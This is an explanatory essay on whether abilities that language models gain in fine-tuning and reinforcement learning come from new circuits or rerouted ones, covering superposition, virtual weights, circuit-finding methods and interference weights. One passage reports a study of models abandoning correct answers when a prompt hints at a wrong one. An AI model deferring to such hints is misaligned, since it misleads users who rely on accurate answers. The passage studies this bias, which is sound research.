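# Whether new circuits can be told apart from rerouted ones under superposition

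## Features, circuits and what training changes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Much of their work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces the base model. They then train it further, and the resulting model can often do things the base model could not.

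An ability gained in training may come from a new circuit, a computation that no part of the base model carried out. It may also come from rerouting, in which the trained model uses old computations unchanged but in other situations, at other strengths or in another order. An engineer can tell whether a part of an ordinary machine is new by checking whether it was there before, but the parts of a neural network overlap. One neuron commonly serves many unrelated computations, so the question of whether a circuit is new or rerouted may not have a definite answer.

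### Features and circuits

At each stage of its computation, a network holds a list of d numbers, called its activations. This list is a vector, an arrow in d-dimensional space, and in large language models d is in the thousands. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's intermediate work, that the model represents, usually as a direction in this space. If the property "this text is French" has the direction v, French text adds some multiple of v to the activations, and a larger multiple means a stronger signal. When several features are active, their vectors add. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three and tentatively favoured one.

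Matrices of weights connect each set of activations to the next. Multiplying a vector by a matrix turns each incoming direction into an outgoing one, so a weight matrix can be read as a map from features to features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, in this way. A copying head turns the feature "X is here" into the feature "say X", while a previous-token head turns it into "the token before this one was X". The matrices are separated by simple nonlinear steps, such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without these steps, a stack of matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

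A circuit is a set of features or components, with the weights joining them, that carries out one identifiable computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one that computes 36 + 59 in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features respond to the two numbers. Others work like entries in a lookup table. One of these is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5. A parallel set of features tracks the rough size of the sum, and together they favour 95. The tracing relied on a stand-in model whose interpretable features replace part of the original network, so the diagram it produced is a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by suppressing or boosting features in the original model, and the effects mostly matched the diagram.

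### Superposition

If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a space of d dimensions could hold d features and no more. Superposition is the representation of more features than that, at the price of some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in a network small enough to understand completely. The network receives n features, squeezes them into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover them:

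h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the n features, each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. In the artificial data, each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Without the ReLU, the network learns the m most important features and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how rarely each feature is active (its sparsity). When features are always active, the network again keeps only m of them. As they become rarer, it begins to store more than m, in directions that are no longer at right angles.

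In the smallest case, two features share a single dimension. Let W be (1, −1), so that the first feature increases h and the second decreases it. If the first has strength 0.7 and the second is absent, h is 0.7. The outputs before the ReLU are 0.7 and −0.7, and the ReLU turns the −0.7 into zero, so both features are recovered perfectly. If both are active, at 0.7 and 0.5, then h is 0.2, and the network outputs 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. This arrangement helps only when the two features rarely occur together.

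When a network represents five equally important sparse features in two dimensions, their directions form a pentagon. A fully active feature produces a false signal of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the two features further away. The ReLU removes the negative signals, and a small negative offset removes the positive ones. Slightly longer feature directions make up for what the offset subtracts from the true signal. The network also tends to put features that often occur together at right angles, while features that rarely occur together share dimensions. This matters for further training, which can cause two features that rarely occurred together to do so more often.

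Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this geometry carries over to real networks. But they found that a small network can compute in superposition as well as store features in it, and much of the later disagreement depends on this finding.

### Virtual weights

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers communicate through a shared vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. A feature written by an early layer can therefore act directly on a much later one, although no single stored weight joins them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed multiplying the matrices along the path between two layers and treating the product as a set of implicit connections, or virtual weights. Far more neurons communicate through the stream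 than it has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about a hundred neurons for every dimension of the stream, and so do the later layers.

For single features the definition is short. Let v_b be the direction that feature b writes, u_a the direction from which feature a takes its input, and W the product of the matrices between them. The virtual weight from b to a is

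u_aᵀ W v_b

The virtual weight from b to a is how much the input to a rises when b rises by one unit. If only the residual stream lies between them, W drops out and the virtual weight is the inner product of their directions.

Suppose a stream has two dimensions, a matrix W has rows (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.6, 1.0), and feature a has input direction u_a = (0.6, 0.8). Feature b writes v_b = (1, 0). Multiplying by W gives (0.8, −0.6), and the inner product with u_a is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so b has no direct effect on a. Feature c writes v_c = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by W gives (0.88, 0.44), and the inner product with u_a is 0.528 + 0.352 = 0.88, so c has a strong direct effect on a.

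### What further training does to the weights

Every method of further training changes the weights in many small steps, each chosen to improve some score. The weight update for one matrix is the sum of these steps, ΔW = W_trained − W_base. The methods differ in where the training text and the score come from.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on a fixed set of example texts, making each next token in them more probable. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives fine-tuning on a teacher's text from distillation by replacing the teacher's full set of probabilities with the one token sampled from it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. In reinforcement learning, the model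 also writes its own answers, but a single reward for the whole answer, often from an automatic check of the result, raises or lowers the probability of every token in it.

In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on mathematics problems using Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights.

| Training | Who writes the text | Signal | Weights left unchanged |
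|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed examples | Every token | 8.1% |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | Teacher's probabilities at every token | 51.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | One reward per answer | 77.2% |

A weight counts as "unchanged" here if any change was too small to survive rounding in the 16-bit format that stores it. The runs also had different starting points, since fine-tuning began from the base model and the other two runs began from the fine-tuned one. The ordering is not guaranteed to hold for other models. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined three models trained by reinforcement learning, using a slightly different threshold. In two of them, 78% and 88% of the weights were unchanged, but in the third only 35% were.

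Researchers also describe an update by its rank, the number of independent directions it uses. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a low rank suggests a small, targeted change and a full rank suggests a diffuse one, but warns that pure noise also has nearly full rank. The rank does not show which features the changed weights connect.

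### One skill applied to the output of another

Suppose a base model has two skills. Skill f deletes a letter that repeats the one before it, so "aab" becomes "ab". Skill g puts every letter in angle quotes, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". The model performs each skill on request, but fails when a user asks it to apply g to the output of f. After further training, it succeeds.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names, then applied reinforcement learning to problems that nest two functions. They tested the model on functions not used in the reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 30% on problems that nest three functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems that nest four. Fine-tuning on correct worked answers to the same two-function problems added less than one percentage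 point on three-function problems.

This result may not generalize. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar experiment with chained algebra problems. Reinforcement learning let a model handle longer chains, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it had each of the separate skills.

Both experiments measured answers, which don't show what changed inside the model. Yuan and colleagues use "new skill" to mean a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing capabilities, and several quite different changes to the weights would fit that description. Their model also writes out its reasoning, so it could pass the output of f to g as text. For simplicity, suppose instead that the network does the whole computation internally before writing anything. Three changes could then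 explain the new ability.

Training may simply have made f and g stronger. Perhaps the base model already passed the output of f to g, but performed each step correctly only 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps succeed in 49% of cases, and raising the accuracy of each step to 95% increases this to about 90%. This is rerouting, since every feature and connection already existed and only their strengths changed. However, this explanation fits the string experiment poorly. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, which would predict about 81% on pairs if the route between them had existed, but accuracy on pairs stayed below 25%.

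Or training may have built a new unit that computes the combination directly. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest building block. For two features x₁ and x₂ that are either 0 or 1, a neuron computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is active only when both are present. A network can also pack many such computations into fewer neurons than one each. If x₁ means "the prompt asks for g of f" and x₂ means "this is an a that does not repeat the letter before it", the neuron can write "«a»" straight into the answer without the intermediate string "ab" ever forming. Deleting the output of f from the activations would then leave the combined skill intact, whereas it would break the skill in a model that had only strengthened f and g. The circuit is plainly new if nothing in the base model computed this function, even spread over many neurons.

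The remaining possibility is that training connected the output of f to the input of g. In the worked example, let b be the output of f, a the input of g, and c the letters of the prompt, on which g normally operates. The base model has a virtual weight of 0.88 from c to a and none from b to a. Changing one of the four entries of W from −0.6 to 0.4 makes the virtual weight from b to a 0.8, and g then operates on what f produces.

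This change fits the definitions of both a rerouted circuit and a new one. It is rerouting because skills f and g compute exactly what they computed before, in a new order. But no part of the base model computed g of f, so the circuit is also new if a circuit includes the weights that join its features. The classification depends on whether we look at the parts or at their arrangement, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

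Superposition makes the case harder. The directions of b and c overlap, so the same edit also raises the c-to-a virtual weight from 0.88 to 1.36. Changing one number has both connected f to g and strengthened the ordinary input of g. If b and c had been at right angles, the edit would not have changed the virtual weight from c. The example was also simplified by starting the weight from f to g at zero. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when millions of features share one residual stream, all of them end up connected, many only through interference weights. These weights exist because features share dimensions, and they don't help the model. A real base model would probably have had some small weight from f to g already, and training that increased it could count as making a connection or as strengthening one.

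## The view that trained models mostly reuse identifiable parts

Many researchers who compare a base model with a trained one treat the question as empirical. They find the circuit that performs a task in each model and compare the two. If the same components do the same jobs in both, training reused the old circuit. If the trained model depends on components or connections that played no part before, or if the old components now do something different, training built at least part of the circuit. On this view, the comparison is still worth making in a borderline case like connecting f to g, because a researcher can report which parts stayed the same and which connections changed.

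### How researchers find a circuit

To compare circuits, a researcher first represents each model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention. An edge connects a node to a later node that reads its output from the residual stream. Nearly every node can read the output of every earlier node, so the full graph has far more edges than matter for any one task.

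Activation patching is the basic tool for finding the components that matter. The researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The apple is in Box F ... Box F contains the", and again on an altered prompt with other objects and letters. The researcher then repeats the first run but overwrites one component's activations with those from the second. If the probability of "apple" falls, the answer depends on something the component carries. Path patching overwrites only what one component passes to one other component, so it tests an edge instead of a node.

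Testing every edge separately is too slow for a large model. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using gradients, which measure how fast the output score changes when an activation changes slightly. The estimated effect of an edge is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient. This can go badly wrong where the network has flat stretches. Suppose an edge carries e = 0 on the altered prompt and e = 2 on the original, and the output score is ReLU(e − 1). The true effect is 1, but the gradient at e = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero as well. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over m points between the two values:

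effect ≈ (e_original − e_altered) × (1/m) × (sum of the gradients at the m points)

With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, so the estimate is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, close to the true effect.

The researcher keeps the edges or heads with the largest effects, switches off the rest, and measures how well the model performs. Faithfulness is the circuit's performance divided by the full model's. A value near 1 means the circuit is sufficient for the task, though another circuit might be sufficient too.

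### Early evidence for reuse

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the open model Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions. Each prompt described seven objects in seven lettered boxes and asked what one box contained. Two of the fine-tuned models had trained only on arithmetic, yet they answered 82% of the box questions correctly, compared with 66% for the base model.

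Prakash and colleagues used path patching on the base model and found four groups of attention heads, 72 heads in total. The first group gathers information about the structure of the list. The second detects the position of the right object, and the third passes that position to the end of the prompt. The last group uses the position to fetch the object. They then kept the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models and switched off all the others.

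| Model | Further training | Full model | 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, low-rank update | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero. In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the whole base model.

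Each group of heads also kept its function, carrying the same kind of information in all four models. Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching activations between pairs of prompts, chosen so that the model's new answer would show what kind of information a group carries. For example, if patching makes the model name whichever object is in a certain place in the list, the group carries a position rather than a name or a letter.

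They also introduced cross-model activation patching, which moves activations between two models on the same prompt. When they replaced the outputs of the object-fetching heads in Llama-7B with those from an arithmetic model, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to the arithmetic model's level. That is not very surprising, because those heads write the answer itself. Replacing the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially. This result is more informative, because Llama-7B's own later heads had to use a position that the other model had computed. Both models must therefore represent positions in much the same way.

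Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, had reached a similar conclusion with small models whose skills they chose themselves. In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter, almost always *a*, appeared in artificial strings. Fine-tuning then taught it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small added step like this a wrapper.

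After fine-tuning with a low learning rate (the size of each training step), removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the old skill. A probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. Retraining on the old task also took less time than learning it for the first time. If counting b had been fairly common in pretraining, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. If counting b had been rare, the old skill took about 3,000 steps to return, compared with 4,500 for a model that had only learned to count b. The speedup was therefore smallest in the setting where the pruning results pointed most clearly to a wrapper.

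Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists and then retrained them to include twists. After 30 steps, 44% to 88% of the stories contained a twist, compared with 31% for a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. But the design of the counting experiment favours wrappers, because the data contained a shortcut that a wrapper could use. When the researchers wrote the counting program directly into the weights, a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut did change what the model attended to.

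A third early result came from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied direct preference optimization (DPO) by using it to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Each neuron in an MLP layer has a key vector, which is the direction it responds to, and a value vector, which is the direction it writes. Some value vectors in the base model promote insults and obscenities.

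DPO reduced the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' value vectors barely changed. Every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. Small changes spread over the earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so these neurons were less active. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the key vectors ten times longer, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458. This looks like almost pure rerouting, since the old computation was intact and the model had only stopped triggering it.

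Later work confirmed that DPO hardly changes the value vectors but found that the bypass explains little of its effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set only the toxic neurons of the base model to the activity they have after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's full reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, and between 2.5% and 16.5% in three larger models. To come close to the full effect, they had to patch four groups of neurons that together make up more than half of all MLP neurons, most of which shifted only slightly. These results still support reuse, but the reused parts are too numerous for a researcher to name in a short list.

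*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides more recent support. Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three of five models, eight attention heads accounted for 69% to 92% of these reversals on multiple-choice questions. To test whether later training had built this behaviour into the heads, Gupta and colleagues copied some of the heads' weights from the base model into the trained model. These weights help determine which tokens a head attends to and what it outputs, but the trained model still followed hints about as often as before. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints, was enough to make it follow hints when the question was in chat format.

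Gupta and colleagues' most direct test of rerouting examined the final stage of reinforcement learning, which made two models more responsive to hints. An attention pattern specifies how much a head takes from each earlier position in the text. In six middle layers, they swapped the attention patterns of the model from before this stage and the model from after it. The swap moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour, although its weights did not change.

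### Larger changes on tasks the base model does badly

In most of these experiments, the base model could already do the task fairly well, or training changed only how readily it did something. When a model already has a working circuit, training can easily raise the score by improving that circuit. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore chose arithmetic tasks that the base model does badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2%.

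Wang and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the circuit at successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, keeping the top 5% of edges. They define the change rate as the average number of nodes (or edges) that enter or leave the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, divided by the number in the initial circuit. On the three tasks they report in most detail, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. The early layers changed little, while the middle layers gained and lost many edges. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reorganizing the connections between existing components.

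Part of this gap comes from how the graph is built. A node stays in the circuit if any of its edges is in the top 5%, so nodes will tend to look more stable than edges. An edge can also enter the top 5% without getting stronger, because another edge has weakened. The ratio therefore doesn't establish that training created new connections.

One of their experiments resembles the earlier example of applying g to the output of f. The base model solved 0.9% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, and fine-tuning raised this to about 60% or more. Of the 100 strongest edges in the circuit for the two-step task, 69 were also among the 100 strongest in the combined circuits for the single steps. This fits the idea that the model assembled the new skill from old ones. But the circuits for addition and multiplication already shared 51 of their top 100 edges, so much of the overlap may reflect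 what all arithmetic has in common.

A more drastic kind of retraining, which turns an autoregressive language model into a masked diffusion model, produced larger changes. An autoregressive model, the ordinary kind, writes from left to right and uses only the text so far. A masked diffusion model starts from a text full of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the words on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two pairs of models from before and after such retraining, keeping the 1,000 strongest edges in each model and using only prompts that both models answered correctly. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B, the diffusion model made from it. Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, and depth is the average layer,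 weighted by importance.

| Task | Edge overlap | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Give a year later than a stated one | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |

An overlap of 0.193 means the circuits shared about 324 of their 1,000 edges, while 0.008 means about 16. The first two tasks depend mostly on earlier text, and the last two on the whole sequence. The computation for the last two moved about ten layers towards the input. The second pair of models showed the same contrast in depth, although its overlaps were mostly lower.

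Even when the overlap between circuits is low, a model can rely heavily on the edges they share. On the first task, removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining keeps the old circuits where they still suit the task and reorganizes them where they don't. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the new training objective from that of the new data, because both changed at once.

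### Attention heads that emerge in training

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) studies attention heads that emerge when models are trained for reasoning. It defines an emergent head as one that belongs to the trained model's circuit for a task but not to the base model's. All of these heads existed before training, so "emergent" means only that they are new to the circuit. In models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, about two-thirds of the base circuit's heads remained and many others joined them. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, a few heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and few of them remained at the end. Park and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning adds new pathways, while reinforcement learning mostly improves old ones. The contrast was weaker in a Llama model, where GRPO also brought in many heads.

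Their tests of whether the emergent heads matter gave mixed results. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, switching off some of these heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The score on the 2025 competition fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. But in a model with 7 billion weights, switching off emergent heads raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Some emergent heads may also belong to a new style of writing rather than a new way of reasoning, because the search for circuits relied on how each model usually opens an answer. In the base model, they looked for heads that favour openings like "To determine", and in the trained model, they looked for heads that favour openings like "Okay, so I have this problem".

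Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a circuit. They studied one model with three billion weights on science questions. Of the 297 attention heads in its original circuit, 52% were in the circuit after fine-tuning and 68% were in it after further reinforcement learning.

Even unrelated circuits would overlap a great deal here because the circuits are so large. The original circuit contained just over half of the model's heads, and the circuit after fine-tuning contained 46%. A random selection of 46% of the heads would include about 46% of the original circuit, so the 52% that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found is barely above chance. The 68% overlap after reinforcement learning is better evidence of reuse, since chance would produce about 51%.

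### How the verdict depends on what one counts

In the entity-tracking experiment, how much of the trained circuit seems new depends on the measure used. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit afresh in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. About 59% of the heads in the trained circuit are therefore new, but the original 72 provide almost nine-tenths of the trained model's accuracy, which suggests that the model mostly reuses the old circuit.

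Prakash and colleagues did not count edges, but a rough calculation suggests that edges changed even more than heads. If all four groups of heads grew in the same proportion, each is now about 2.4 times its former size. The number of possible edges between one group and the next would then be about six times larger, and only about 17% of them would join two original heads. The algorithm, however, is the same. Both models find the position of the right object and use it to fetch the object, and the added heads do the same jobs as the old ones. A researcher could therefore report from one experiment that training built most of the circuit, an even larger share of its edges, or no new mechanism.

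The results for masked diffusion models conflict in a similar way. The task of filling in a missing phrase had slightly higher edge overlap than the task of naming the recipient, which suggests more reuse, but its computation moved ten layers, compared with three for naming the recipient.

### Choosing the level in advance

Defenders of the comparison can reply that whether the heads changed and whether the algorithm changed are separate questions, each with a definite answer, and that a researcher can choose between them before looking at the results. The choice often depends on the purpose of the research. A developer who wants to know whether DPO has removed a harmful ability should ask whether the old neurons still produce it when active. Lee and colleagues answered that question for GPT-2 Medium, and a count of changed edges would not alter the answer. But someone who wants to reuse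 a circuit diagram of the base model needs to know which edges changed.

The rules can also cover how much change counts and which controls to use. Gupta and colleagues set such rules before they swapped attention patterns. The swap in the six middle layers had to move behaviour more than twice as far as the strongest control swap in other layers. One of the two models failed this test because some random sets of layers had as large an effect as the middle ones. Those sets all included a layer containing one of the circuit's most important heads. They then specified new controls that left this layer out, and every random set moved less than 30% of the difference. The second test is somewhat weaker evidence because they designed it after seeing the first one fail, but readers could see that failure because the rule had been set in advance.

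Varying an arbitrary choice can also show which conclusions depend on it. Kong and colleagues repeated their comparison with circuits of 50 to 1,000 edges. The exact overlaps changed with circuit size, but the move to earlier layers on the last two tasks remained, so that finding is more reliable than any particular overlap figure.

A good set of rules would also include a baseline for how much circuits change without any training. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts and measured how many edges stayed in the circuit, but they used the result to show that their circuits were more stable than those of an untrained network. The same method could measure how much two circuits from the same model differ, and only a larger difference would count as an effect of training.

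Even the best rules assume that each model has one correct circuit at the chosen level. But superposition may make it common for several circuits to explain the same behaviour equally well. The search could then find one of them in the base model and another in the trained model, even though training had changed neither.

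## The view that superposition removes the sharp line

A sceptic can accept every measurement from these comparisons and still deny that "new" and "rerouted" describe two different kinds of change. On this view, circuits that share neurons and weights have no definite boundaries, so whether a circuit existed before training depends on how strong a connection must be to count, and on which data and list of features the researcher uses. The argument combines published results, but none of the papers that supply its premises defends it as a whole. Some of the premises are much stronger than others.

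### Weak connections between almost all features

The open model Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream and more than 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes, and it needs an output direction for every token. Some overlap is unavoidable. If n directions of length 1 share d dimensions, the average squared inner product between two of them is at least

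(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

This is the Welch bound. For Llama's tokens it is about 0.00024, which corresponds to a typical inner product of about 0.015. The bound limits only the average, so in principle most pairs could be exactly at right angles while a few overlapped heavily. But training moves the weights in many small steps, which rarely leave an inner product at exactly zero.

The base model will therefore nearly always have some weak connection from skill f to skill g, so whether training added this connection or strengthened it is a matter of degree.

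Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these faint connections in the small network that squeezes features into fewer dimensions and recovers them. They used 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and 20 dimensions. The network can be seen as 100 simple circuits, each of which copies one feature to itself. Its virtual weights form a 100 × 100 matrix, U = WᵀW. If copying were perfect, the 100 diagonal entries would be 1 and the other 9,900 would be 0. That matrix would have rank 100, but U has rank at most 20 because everything passes through 20 dimensions. If the network copies all 100 features, some off-diagonal entries must therefore be nonzero, and these are the interference weights.

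Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, roughly the value that training would produce if the features did not have to share dimensions. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if removing it raises the network's loss (its average error) and interference if it doesn't.

The definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1.0 and the observed weight is 0.7, the weight is a real connection containing −0.3 of interference under the first definition, but all 0.7 of it is real under the second as long as the network does worse without it. Nearly every weight is therefore a mixture under the first definition, while the second gives a yes or no for each weight once the researcher chooses how large a rise in loss to require. Olah and colleagues used 0.0001 in one test. They also built a more complex network,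 with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a researcher could not have separated them by discarding the small ones.

Two circuits can even share a single weight. In an appendix, Olah and colleagues consider a network that must double each of two features but has only one dimension to represent them. The network gives the features opposite directions, as in the earlier two-feature example. Doubling h then turns 0.7 into 1.4 for the first feature and −0.7 into −1.4 for the second, so one weight of 2 serves both circuits. Adding the weights the circuits would have had separately gives 4 instead of the correct 2. Olah and colleagues suggest that circuits may often combine more like a maximum than a sum.

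Suppose the weight is 1 in the base model, and further training on examples of only the first feature raises it to 2. The trained model also doubles the second feature, which appeared in none of the examples. There is no way to divide the change of 1 into a share for each circuit. One could treat the shared weight as a single unit, as methods that split a network's weights into components might. But if the two directions overlap only partly, the circuits share their weights only partly, and Olah and colleagues find this reading less natural.

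### An inventory of 331 million connections

A toy network with known features may exaggerate the problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on real text. They expanded it into virtual weights between its tokens, text positions, features and outputs. The features came from a transcoder, a stand-in for the MLP layer that approximates its output using only a few active features at a time. The expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights, because each pair has its own weight instead of sharing a 256-dimensional residual stream.

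Some of these connections make no sense. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "IN" comes just before the final "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions". This connection exists because the directions overlap, and it can only make predictions worse, since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness estimates how much removing it changes the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss on average, which is Olah and colleagues' second definition. Loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. For the direct weights from "IN", effectiveness varied by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap separating weights that matter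 from those that don't. They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective.

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.011 nats means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 1%, and a rise of 0.070 nats means it falls by about 7%. Neither cut-off is obviously right. A researcher who keeps 30% of the weights will list about 50 million connections that a researcher who keeps 15% leaves out. If training later strengthens one of these connections, the first researcher will report a stronger connection and the second will report a new one.

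But a continuum can still have clear ends. In a sample of 1,111 weights, Turner and colleagues found only helpful weights at the highest levels of effectiveness. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. They estimated that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. If training moves a connection from the lowest levels of effectiveness to the highest, any sensible cut-off will count it as new. The sceptic's argument applies to the middle, where helpful and harmful weights are mixed. The middle may be large, since nearly half of the weights in a bigger sample were helpful on average, most of them only slightly.

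Comparing separately trained networks gives another way to tell real connections from interference. Olah and colleagues trained their toy network twice with different random seeds, which set its starting weights and the sampling of its data. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still did not agree. This suggests a test for the weak connection from f to g that needs no cut-off on size. If the connection appears in base models trained from several seeds, something in the data probably produced it. If its sign varies from seed to seed, it is probably an accident of how the features were packed. The test would be hard to run on a large model because it requires several rounds of pretraining and a way to match features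 between the resulting models. Olah and colleagues describe their findings as very preliminary.

Removing one weight at a time can mislead because weights can cancel. One feature in Turner and colleagues' model is active at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position information reaches it both directly and through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. If only one were removed, its weights could look helpful even though the two together do little. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) avoids this problem by learning a ranking of weights and testing them in groups. In a toy network modelled on Olah and colleagues' work, keeping only the top-ranked weights brought the loss below that of the complete network. At least in that small case, the interference could be separated from the rest and was raising the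 loss.

### A harmful connection that becomes useful

Helpfulness is an average over some body of text, so changing the text can turn an interference weight into a real one without altering any weight. Neither Olah and colleagues nor Turner and colleagues draw this conclusion about further training, but their second definition implies it.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" shows how. Suppose it adds c to the score from which the model computes the probability of "utions", and let p be that probability with the connection in place. Suppose also that "utions" really does come next in a fraction q of the cases where "IN" appears. If p is the same each time, a formula from Turner and colleagues' appendix gives the average helpfulness in these cases:

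helpfulness = q × c + ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−c)))

If c is 1 and p is 0.02, the second term is about −0.013. In the original training text q is 0, so the connection is harmful. If a company then fine-tunes the model on documents about a product called INutions, and q rises to 5%, the helpfulness becomes 0.05 − 0.013 = 0.037 and the same connection counts as real. It starts to count as real when q passes about 1.3%.

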